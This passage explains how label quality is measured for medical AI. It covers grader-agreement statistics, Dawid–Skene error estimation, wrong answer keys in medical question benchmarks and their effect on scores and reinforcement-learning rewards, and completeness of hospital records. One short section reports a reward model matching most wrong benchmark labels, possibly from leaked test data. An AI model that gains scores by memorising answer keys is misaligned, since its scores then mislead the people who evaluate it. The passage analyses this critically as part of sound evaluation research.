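This is often called the kappa paradox, but the lower value reflects a real difference in agreement on positive images. Where 10% of the images are positive, each grader agrees with only half of the other's positive calls, compared with 90% where half the images are positive. A low kappa doesn't prove that the graders are less accurate, though. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.64 if half the images are positive and 0.25 if 5% are. Kappas from a screening programme and a specialist clinic are therefore not comparable. Alongside kappa, a report should give its confidence interval and the agreement on positive and negative images separately. With only 100 images, the interval around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.77.

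Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information on a scale with ordered grades. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

where oᵢⱼ is the observed share of images with grade i from one grader and j from the other, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. With the common quadratic penalty, (i − j)², confusing "none" with "proliferative" costs 16 times as much as a one-step difference. The specialists' majority and the adjudicated grades in Krause and colleagues' study matched exactly on 94% of photographs. Their counts give an unweighted kappa of 0.79 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.91, so the choice of formula alone can make the same grades look good or excellent. The quadratic penalty also treats a slip from none to mild like one from mild to moderate, although only the latter changes whether the patient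 sees a specialist.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of graders. For each image, Fleiss' kappa calculates the share of grader pairs that agree. If three graders answer moderate, moderate and mild, that share is one third. Fleiss' kappa then averages the shares across images and applies the same correction, calculating chance agreement from all graders' pooled answers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Both depend on how the user chooses to measure the distance between two answers.

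| Statistic | Graders | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | The same two throughout | Ordered grades |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per image, not necessarily the same people | Unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps allowed | Categories, ordered grades or measurements |

Metric Hub also includes correlation between labellers as a measure of label noise, as Becker and colleagues describe. Correlation has the same weakness for grades as it had for oximeters. If one grader is always one step harsher than a colleague, their grades correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

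### Why agreement is not accuracy

Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two labellers who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have perfect agreement, even after correction for chance. A more realistic danger is that an image misleads every labeller in the same way, for example because a speck of dust looks like a lesion.

Training can raise agreement between graders without showing that their grades are right. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, from 2025, two retina fellows graded 50 eyes, and a senior specialist settled their differences at weekly meetings. After eight meetings, their kappa on the five-grade scale was 0.91. They had learned to apply the same rules, presumably the senior specialist's. The meetings helped less with measuring the area of retina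 that had lost its blood supply. Agreement on that was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation (a similar statistic for continuous measurements) of 0.49.

Most forms of adjudication also miss shared errors, because experts usually review only disagreements. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, two optometrists graded the photographs and a senior specialist reviewed only those they disagreed on. In *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, also from 2026, two ophthalmologists discussed their differences and called in a senior colleague if they couldn't agree. Suppose each of two graders misses 25% of the patients who need referral, about the rate of the individual graders in Krause and colleagues' study. If their misses are independent, both overlook about 6% of these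 patients, and nobody reviews those photographs. If they both overlook the same faint lesions, the figure could reach 25%. Krause and colleagues' specialists also discussed only disagreements, so a lesion that all three missed counts as absent in the reference grades.

The problem gets worse when one of the graders is the model under test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a nationwide study from 2019, accepted the grade for some images without adjudication if the algorithm and the regional grader agreed. Any mistake they shared then counted as a correct answer for both.

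### Estimating each grader's errors without the truth

Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate the accuracy of individual clinicians when the right answers are unknown. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated 45 patients' health before surgery on a four-point scale. All five worked from the same standard forms, and one rated every form three times.

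The unknowns in the model are the true class of each patient, the share πₖ of patients in each class k, and an error table for each rater. Each table is a transition matrix like those for the skin cancer and X-ray labels, and its entry θⱼₖₗ is the probability that rater j answers l when the true class is k. The true classes would be easy to estimate if the error tables were known, and vice versa, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the two.

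Suppose that three graders decide whether five patients need referral.

| Photograph | A | B | C | Starting probability | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 67% | 73% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0% | 4% |

1. **Starting guess.** The probability that a patient needs referral is the share of "yes" votes.
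2. **Error tables.** These probabilities add up to 8/3 patients who need referral and 7/3 who don't, so the estimated share who need it is 8/15. Grader A said yes to photographs 1, 2 and 3, which together hold 7/3 of the 8/3 patients who need referral. A's estimated sensitivity is therefore 7/8. The same photographs hold 2/3 of a patient who doesn't need referral, out of 7/3, so A's false positive rate is 2/7. For B the two rates are 5/8 and 1/7, and for C they are 6/8 and 3/7.
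3. **New probabilities.** For photograph 2, the votes were yes, yes and no. If the patient needs referral, the product of the relevant rates is 8/15 × 7/8 × 5/8 × 2/8 = 0.073. If not, it is 7/15 × 2/7 × 1/7 × 4/7 = 0.011. The new probability is 0.073 ÷ (0.073 + 0.011) = 87%.
4. **Repetition.** Steps 2 and 3 continue until the numbers stop changing.

Photographs 2 and 3 each got two out of three votes for referral, but photograph 2 now looks more likely to need it, because B rarely votes for referral without good reason, while C does so too readily.

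A reliable minority can even outweigh a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two mediocre raters choose the rarer of two categories and a better rater chooses the more common one. The probability that the two mediocre raters are right is only 11%.

Five photographs are far too few in practice. With further rounds on this example, A's estimated error rate slowly approaches zero. Pullin and colleagues warn that the original method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time. Two graders are also too few for a yes-or-no question without further information, because their answers provide only three independent numbers and the model has five unknowns.

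The model's central assumption is that raters err independently once the true class is fixed, which allows step 3 to multiply their rates. Faint lesions and convincing artefacts break this assumption because they mislead several graders at once. If A and B both mistake the same dust for haemorrhages, the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and lowers its estimate of C's accuracy, even though C is right. It then gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and adding more photographs of the same kind won't correct the error.

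The method is still used. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to a single AI reader that looks at each tissue slide several times. It recovered the reader's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for other muscle, without being given any correct labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) runs the model in reverse, drawing labels from nine simulated dermatologists for each image from an error table, because no readings by several doctors are publicly available for that dataset. The simulated errors depend only on the diagnosis, not on the image, so this kind of test can't show how well a method works on images that everyone misreads.

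### Majority vote, adjudication or all the opinions

A majority vote takes little effort, but it discards the grade of a lone grader who noticed a lesion the others missed. It also needs a rule for cases without a majority. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* excluded any eye to which three ophthalmologists gave three different grades, which removes some of the hardest cases and makes the test easier than clinical practice.

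Adjudication recovers many of those lesions, but it takes several specialists' time, and a confident speaker may sway the others. Adjudication suits test sets best, because they are smaller and every error in them distorts the score.

The third option is to keep every opinion. If two of three graders say moderate and one says mild, the label becomes 67% moderate and 33% mild, called a soft label. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025) reports that a model for grading prostate tissue performed better when trained on soft labels than on majority votes. Some of its measures compare the model's output with the full spread of opinions, which favours a model trained on that spread.

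### When the image does not settle the diagnosis

Soft labels make most sense when the disagreement is justified. *The problem with the ‘truth’* argues for them in endometriosis, where scans, surgery and tissue samples often point to different answers and experts speak of levels of suspicion. A yes-or-no label would overstate how much is known about such a case.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from labellers' mistakes or inexperience, and can be reduced by using more or better labellers. Inherent uncertainty comes from the case itself, for example when two conditions can't be told apart from a photograph alone, and adding labellers will not remove it.

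Stutz and colleagues studied photographs of skin conditions, for which dermatologists had ranked the possible diagnoses from a list of 419. The usual procedure gives each diagnosis a weight of one divided by its rank, adds up the weights across dermatologists and treats the diagnosis with the highest total as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible versions of the combined opinion for each case. Annotation certainty is the share of these versions that have the most common top diagnosis. A diagnostic model's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the share of versions whose top diagnosis is among the model's suggestions, averaged over all cases.

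For one lesion, six dermatologists were divided mainly between haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. The usual weights ranked haemangioma first. Two models included haemangioma among their three suggestions, so conventional scoring would give both full marks. Only one of them also suggested melanoma. Its uncertainty-adjusted accuracy was 1.00, compared with 0.70 for the other.

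At least a quarter of the cases had an annotation certainty well below 1. Measured accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable versions, enough to change which of two similar models scores higher. Two dermatologists who discussed some of the most disputed cases with Stutz and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. This was an informal exercise with two people, but it contrasts with the retinopathy study, where many differences came from overlooked lesions.

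The adjusted scores are not objective either, because they depend on how reliable the statistical model assumes the dermatologists to be. There is no agreed way to set this, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of settings. Using a different statistical model also lowered the score of the model that left out melanoma from 0.70 to 0.52.

Ordinary accuracy is not very informative for cases on which experts are evenly split. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may score no better on these cases than someone who labels at random. If doctors divide equally over a yes-or-no question and one more vote decides the official answer, another expert will match that answer half the time. Scoring clear and disputed cases separately would at least reveal the problem.

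### A decision still needs one answer

The obvious objection to a label such as "67% refer" is that screening programmes must either refer a patient or not, and a regulator needs to know how often a model chooses correctly. This objection has some force in retinopathy, because deciding on referral is simpler than grading. Of the 113 photographs on which the specialists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade, only 35 would have led to a different referral decision.

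It works less well for skin conditions. Stutz and colleagues grouped the 419 diagnoses into low, medium and high risk, but many cases remained uncertain.

A label can also preserve disagreement between graders when the programme needs a single decision. Suppose a programme considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. It should then refer anyone whose probability of needing treatment is above 10%. If one of three equally reliable graders sees moderate disease, the patient is probably above that threshold, but a majority vote would record the eye as not needing referral. It is better to correct clear mistakes by adjudication, keep the remaining doubt in the label, and turn it into a decision only at the end.

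That requires datasets to preserve each labeller's answers, which many don't. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with each of three dermatologists, leaving that dermatologist's opinion out of the reference answer. This avoids the advantage that the retina specialists had in Krause and colleagues' study. All three dermatologists had judged the photographs usable in 318 cases, but the public files don't clearly separate their diagnoses. Individual opinions could be reconstructed for only 78 of these cases, which were more ambiguous than the other 240.

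## Wrong answer keys in test data: medical question benchmarks

Developers compare medical language models on standard tests called benchmarks. The answer key usually gives one answer to each question, and software marks every other answer as wrong. If the key has the wrong answer to a question, a model that answers it correctly loses the mark.

### How answers become scores

The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each typically describes a patient and offers four answers. A model's score is the share of questions on which its choice matches the key. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the best two both scored 94.7%. The pass mark is 60%, and human experts score about 87%.

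*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests clinical calculations instead. The model reads a patient's history and works out one of 55 common scores or quantities, such as the risk of readmission to hospital. A numerical answer generally counts as right if it is within 5% of the key. To produce the key, GPT-3.5 matched patient histories to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values each calculation needed, and scripts computed the results. The creators then reviewed the 1,047 test cases by hand.

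### The physician review of MedQA

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini models that scored 91.1% on MedQA. To interpret the score, they had 18 US primary care physicians review the whole test set, with at least three for each question. The physicians first answered the question and noted any missing information, such as a figure. They then saw the official answer and could change their own.

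Saab and colleagues drew random committees of three ratings per question 1,000 times and counted a fault only when the whole committee agreed on it. On average, 3.8% of questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong key and 0.7% had several defensible answers, for a total of 7.4%. The same physician's rating could appear more than once in a committee, so the rule did not require three physicians to agree. If two of three physicians found a fault, about 30% of committees still unanimously agreed the fault was present.

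The 2.9% may be too low, because seeing the key influenced the physicians. The overlap between their answers rose from about 50% to about 75% once they had seen it. Some presumably noticed their own mistakes, but others may have deferred to the key. The figure could also be too high, because the physicians were generalists who spent about four minutes on each question and may have rejected some correct answers from other specialties.

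Excluding the faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's score only to 91.8%, which implies that the model had matched the key on roughly 80% of them. A match is unsurprising if a question was excluded for a missing figure that wasn't needed to answer it, but if the key is wrong, a match means the model was wrong too. Excluding questions by majority vote of the committee raised the score to 92.9% but removed up to 20.9% of the questions.

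Some faults are obvious to any reader. *Medmarks* (2026) includes a physician's review of samples from several benchmarks. One MedQA question depends on a missing photograph, and one question from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams, has only the letters A to D as its four answer options.

### How wrong keys change scores and rankings

A model's score depends on three quantities:

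score = (1 − e) × s + e × m

where e is the share of questions with a wrong key, s is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is the share of wrong keys that it matches. Suppose that 7% of the keys are wrong.

| | Accuracy on sound questions | Wrong keys matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 0% | 0.93 × 0.96 = 89.3% |
| Model B | 92% | 100% | 0.93 × 0.92 + 0.07 = 92.6% |

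Model A is better at medicine but ranks below Model B. Model B could have learned the wrong answer keys from a copy of the test on the internet, or from training data with the same errors.

A model that has learned every wrong key scores higher than a rival that matches none of them if the rival's lead on sound questions is smaller than e ÷ (1 − e), where e is the share of keys that are wrong. This threshold is 7.5 percentage points when 7% of keys are wrong. With the 2.9% from the MedQA review it is 3.0 points, so model A, which matches none of the wrong keys, would stay ahead by 93.2% to 92.2%.

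Learning every wrong key is an extreme case, but there is evidence of a milder form outside medicine. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven general benchmarks and found that one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) matched 78% of the wrong labels detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with leaked test data or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

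A fixed rate of wrong answer keys matters more as models improve, because those keys account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong. The table assumes that 7% of keys are wrong and that the model matches none of them.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of these due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65.1% | 34.9% | 20% |
| 96% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 65% |
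| 99% | 92.1% | 7.9% | 88% |

A perfect model would score 93%, and a model could score higher only by agreeing with wrong keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in several general benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, the share of bad questions was already larger than the error rate reported for leading models.

The gaps between the best models are also small. On MedQA, the top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, or 9 questions. If 2.9% of the answer keys are wrong, 37 questions have a wrong key.

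Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for wrong answer keys among 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks. Twelve models all missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. It made the same judgment about 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. Removing these 125 questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

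This is only mildly reassuring. Every model had missed the first 65 questions, so those couldn't have affected the ranking, and the result depends on the other 60. Clinicians also didn't check the verdicts. The problem seems smaller in MedQA than elsewhere, as only 12 of the 107 questions came from it.

### Relabelling MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench has far more errors. For *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a clinician re-examined every questionable test case, and the researchers removed 108 cases, or about 10%. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found many more by recalculating the answers. They worked in three steps:

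1. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each official answer, and how it had been derived, in five separate runs. In 279 of the 1,047 test cases (26.6%), at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error.
2. The same model then calculated each answer afresh, again five times, without seeing the official one. The runs agreed well enough to give a new answer in 887 cases. It differed from the official answer by more than 5% in 220 of them, and in another 66 the new answer was that the history didn't allow the calculation. Together these are 27.3% of the test set.
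3. Three physicians recalculated 50 of the cases in which the old and new answers differed most, with one physician per case. The new answer matched the physician's in 37 cases and the official answer did so in 10.

Some of the official answers made no medical sense. In one case, GPT-4 had mistaken a patient's haemoglobin level for that of albumin, a different blood protein, which gave an albumin level no living person could have. Another case required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

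The 27% that Ye and colleagues describe as a minimum isn't a firm lower limit, because the physicians confirmed the official answer in 10 of the 50 disputed cases they reviewed. If the same proportion held for all 286 disputed cases, about 229 official answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The share could be even lower, because the physicians reviewed the cases where the official and new answers differed most. But there are probably also errors among the 160 cases without a new answer, and among those where the two answers agree. An error rate of about a quarter is therefore plausible.

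Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the official answers. Ye and colleagues concluded from the new answers that these scores understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Part of that difference may come from shared mistakes, since a language model produced most of the new answers and may make the same errors as the models being tested.

Correcting the key can't settle every case. Many histories cover weeks or months of illness, and the question doesn't specify the day for which the model should calculate the score. In other cases the answer depends on which edition of a guideline applies.

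The benchmark's creators have since released revised versions. Ye and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's models on the original and on version 1.2.

| Model | Original version | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6% | 80.5% |

The order stayed the same, but the gap grew from 12 to 15 points. Corrected keys can't explain the whole rise, because about 70% of the test cases and their annotations were new. A MedCalc-Bench score therefore means little without a version number, and Anthropic gave none when it published its own results for these models. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release because of the audits and compares models only within that version.

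### Why reviewing only the misses biases the score

Physicians can't recheck thousands of answers, so researchers use models to select suspicious ones for review. Ye and colleagues chose cases by the difference between two answers. Land used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label. Among all flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

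Like confident learning, this kind of selection misses wrong keys that match the models' answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* therefore treats its error counts as lower bounds. Correcting keys only on questions a model was marked wrong on also overstates that model's accuracy.

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
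|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 855, marked right | 95, marked wrong |
| Wrong key | 30, marked wrong | 20, marked right |

The model scores 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%, but it answered 885 questions correctly, or 88.5%. A physician who reviews only the 125 answers marked wrong finds the 30 that were right, which raises the score to 90.5%, but misses the 20 wrong answers that were marked right. The review therefore changes a score that was 1 percentage point too low into one that is 2 points too high.

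Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reviewed the code of all 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench and fixed more than 20 errors. In one, a misspelt variable name gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. Krohn-Grimberghe then estimated how well a model could do on a revised version with 1,100 cases if the prompt included the formula. One model solved 902 cases, and a stronger one, GPT-5.2-Thinking, solved 140 of the remaining 198. Together they solved 94.7%, which would be the stronger model's accuracy if it also solved the first 902. A review of the last 58 cases found that the key or the scoring was at fault in 19 and that 10 were ambiguous. Counting all 29 as correct gives an upper estimate of 97.4%.

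The review didn't cover the 1,042 answers already marked right. The formulas in the prompts came from the benchmark's own code, so a model that followed a faulty formula could have matched an answer key with the same fault.

To avoid the bias, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the answers marked right. In the example with 1,000 questions, checking 175 of the 875 answers marked right would turn up about 4 wrong keys, or about 20 among all 875. The 95% confidence interval for that total would run from about 8 to 50, so a precise correction needs a larger sample. If reviewers correct the keys to questions that one model missed and then rescore all its rivals, that model has an advantage, because the wrong keys it matched are still in place.

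Language models are also imperfect reviewers. Ye and colleagues point out that their five runs used the same model, so a vote among them wouldn't catch a scoring rule that the model consistently misapplies. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that on ImageNet-A, a difficult set of ordinary photographs, model judges missed almost all the labelling errors that a human annotator found.

### Wrong keys as training rewards

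Developers also use answer keys to train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, software rewards the attempts that match the key, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. A wrong key therefore changes how the model answers later questions.

Suppose a model attempts a case eight times and the answer key is wrong. Five attempts give the right answer, two give other wrong answers, and one matches the key. The matching attempt earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 1/8. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, so it reinforces the matching wrong answer with a weight of +7/8 and discourages each right answer with a weight of −1/8. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) distinguishes false positives, which are rewards for wrong solutions, from false negatives, which are right solutions that go unrewarded. The wrong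 key causes both here. A faulty program for comparing answers with the key can have the same effect even when the key is correct, as *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes.

If none of the eight attempts matches the wrong key, they all get the same score and the model learns almost nothing from the case. The harm therefore depends on whether the model can produce the wrong answer. It will rarely reproduce a misread blood value, but it can easily learn to ignore liver disease if the key ignores it for every patient.

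Ye and colleagues measured the effect by training two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the official answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones.

| Test | Official answers as reward | Recalculated answers as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with a physician's answer | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with a recalculated answer | 62.6% | 71.4% |

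Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' cases, so even training on the flawed key helped. The 13.5-point difference on those cases overstates the effect on an ordinary case, because the researchers chose them for how much the two keys disagreed. The reported confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, also looks too narrow for 50 cases and seems to reflect variation between stages of training. The second test is larger, but its answers came from the same procedure that produced the better model's rewards, which favours that model. The better model's advantage was only about 1 point on MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench.

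### Rubrics instead of a key

Questions from real patients rarely have one right answer, so OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark scores free-text replies against criteria such as whether a reply recommends urgent care in an emergency. A language model judges whether the reply meets each criterion, and researchers check its judgments against those of physicians.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Since they considered the criterion met 77% of the time, that corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of a little under 0.4. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, two physicians reached a kappa of 0.51.

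Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the patient's question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, because they would address about 3% of its variation.

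Physicians' agreement can also depend on which model wrote the replies. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 such judgments. Agreement was poor in about 6% of cases for the three models whose replies were judged most consistently, but in 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some models' scores are therefore less certain than others', even on the same questions.

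Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, with Gemma-4-31B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new grader's agreement with physicians was 0.698, slightly above the 0.672 agreement among physicians. Yet on one part of the benchmark it gave the same model a score 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, and it was more lenient on other criteria. No single adjustment can convert one grader's scores into the other's, so only scores from the same grader are comparable.

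## Completeness: hospital records with missing data

Researchers can't recheck a missing value the way they can a wrong label or answer key. They also have to decide which absent values count as missing, and for hospital records that decision can change the result severalfold. *Enabling the Reuse of Electronic Health Record Data through Data Quality Assessment* (Weiskopf, 2015) details the 2013 study mentioned earlier, in which a team at Columbia University applied four definitions of a complete record to the same New York hospital database.

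### Four definitions of a complete record

The table gives each definition, the rule the team used to compare it with the others, and the share of records that met that rule.

| Definition | What a complete record contains | Rule | Complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Everything that staff observed | At least one visit with a written note | 18.5% |
| Breadth | Every type of data that the task requires | Date of birth, sex, a diagnosis, a laboratory test and a medication order | 11.4% |
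| Density | Enough data points over time | At least 15 laboratory results or medication orders, adjusted for uneven spacing | 11.8% |
| Predictive | Enough information to predict an outcome | A model correctly predicts whether a gap of 180 days or more will follow | 8.4% |

About 27% of records met at least one rule, and 0.6% met all four.

Only documentation completeness does not depend on the task. A person who has never visited the hospital has a complete record in this sense, because there was nothing to document. An anaesthetist who notes blood pressure every five minutes has documented everything good care requires, but the record is incomplete for a researcher studying changes from one heartbeat to the next.

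The shares depend on how strict each definition is. The documentation definition requires a note for every visit, but the comparison accepted records with a single note. Requiring five visits with notes lowers the share from 18.5% to 7.1%, and requiring ten lowers it to 4%. These low figures largely reflect the years before the hospital went digital. Only 23.6% of all visits since 1986 have a note, compared with 98.6% of inpatient visits and 73.8% of outpatient visits in the most recent year.

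Missing medication orders limited breadth the most. Nearly all records had a date of birth and a sex, 44.5% had a diagnosis and 29.3% had a laboratory result, but only 12.6% had a medication order. A researcher who didn't need medications would have counted far more records as complete.

Density matters because 15 tests in one week reveal little about the rest of the year. The density adjustment multiplies the number of data points by a factor that is 1 when they are evenly spaced and smaller when they are not. The share of records with at least five days with data fell from 23.8% to 16.6% after this adjustment, and to 6.5% after a further adjustment for how much of the period the data covered.

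Unlike the other three types, predictive completeness depends on the model as well as the record. A record can count as complete because the model's prediction happened to be correct, and Weiskopf does not specify how good the prediction has to be. One value is enough to predict a patient's age next year, but predicting age at death may fail even with a full record.

According to the review *Digital Health Data Quality Issues*, this four-part definition is well accepted, but studies rarely examine the parts separately and mostly discuss completeness as a whole.

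### Completeness of datasets, records and patients

Once a developer has listed the variables a model needs, counting the missing values is simple. For n patients and p variables, let mᵢⱼ be 1 if patient i has no value for variable j, and 0 otherwise.

| Level | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1 − Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ ÷ (n × p) | Share of all cells that contain a value |
| Record | (number of patients with Σⱼ mᵢⱼ = 0) ÷ n | Share of records without any gap |
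| Patient | 1 − Σⱼ mᵢⱼ ÷ p | Share of one patient's values that are present |

For a single variable, completeness is the share of patients with a value for it, 1 − Σᵢ mᵢⱼ ÷ n. *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record* uses this measure to judge whether hospital records can help find patients for clinical trials.

Suppose that a dataset has 4 patients and 5 variables, and that 4 of the 20 cells are empty.

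| | Each patient lacks one value | One patient lacks four values |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset completeness | 80% | 80% |
| Record completeness | 0% | 75% |
| Patient-level completeness | 80% for everyone | 20% for one patient, 100% for three |

The first column covers two situations. If all four patients lack the same variable, the developer can drop it and every record becomes complete. If each patient lacks a different variable, dropping one variable completes only one record.

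Record completeness falls quickly as the number of variables grows. If 95% of values are present and the gaps are independent of each other, 36% of records with 20 variables are complete (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), but only 8% of records with 50 variables are. In practice, gaps tend to cluster in the same patients, which leaves more records complete. With 20 variables, a dataset with 95% of its values present can have a record completeness anywhere from 0% to 95%.

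Many hospital datasets have a row for each visit instead of each patient, so the developer has to choose whether to measure completeness per visit or per patient. If a patient has a blood pressure reading from one visit out of five, their blood pressure data is complete for a model that needs at least one reading per patient, but 20% complete for a model that needs one per visit.

Some sources report the share of values that are missing as completeness, which would give the example dataset a score of 20% instead of 80%. The same reversal may explain why PTB-XL's metadata scored only 37% while its measurements scored 100%. Reporting the counts, such as "16 of 20 values present", avoids the confusion.

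### Why values are missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability of a gap depends on, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Let R be the pattern of gaps, O the observed values and M the missing values.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(R | O, M) = P(R). The gaps have nothing to do with the patients. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.
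- **Missing at random:** P(R | O, M) = P(R | O). The gaps follow a pattern, but the observed values fully explain it. For example, doctors may test cholesterol more often in older patients, and the record includes everyone's age.
- **Missing not at random:** P(R | O, M) still depends on M. For example, doctors may skip the test for patients who look healthy, in ways that nobody writes down.

Little's test, which Roderick Little published in 1988, checks whether gaps are missing completely at random. It sorts patients by which values they lack and compares the averages of their observed values:

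d² = Σₖ nₖ (ȳₖ − μ̂ₖ)ᵀ Σ̂ₖ⁻¹ (ȳₖ − μ̂ₖ)

Here nₖ is the number of patients with pattern k, and ȳₖ is the vector of their observed averages. μ̂ₖ and Σ̂ₖ are the averages and covariances of the same variables, estimated from the whole dataset. If the gaps are completely random, d² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so an unusually large value is evidence that they are not.

Suppose patients with a cholesterol reading are 62 years old on average and those without one are 48. In all but a very small dataset, a test comparing these averages would reject the hypothesis that readings are missing completely at random. A nonsignificant result is much weaker evidence for that hypothesis, because the sample may be too small or the groups may differ in something other than their averages. In a database with millions of patients, even trivial differences are statistically significant.

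If values aren't missing completely at random, two possibilities remain, and the observed data generally can't distinguish them. In the invented example below, doctors tested 50 of 100 patients. The last two columns show two possibilities for the other 50.

| Cholesterol | Tested | Untested, version 1 | Untested, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Normal | 20 | 20 | 45 |

In version 1, 60 of the 100 patients have high cholesterol, and doctors tested half of the patients with high values and half of those with normal values, so the gaps are random. In version 2, 35 patients have high cholesterol. Doctors tested 30 of them but only 20 of the 65 with normal values, so the gaps depend on the missing values. The hospital's records are identical in both versions. Adding age to the records would let researchers compare patients of the same age, but the same ambiguity would remain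 within each age group.

Outside data can reveal deaths that are missing from patient records. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared the records of lung cancer patients with a national death index. Among patients whose deaths were missing from the records, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying and 74% within four months. Analysts who had only the records would have treated these patients as alive when last seen. For one group of treatments, this made median survival look about half a month too long. In a simulation where the records captured only 63.4% of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months.

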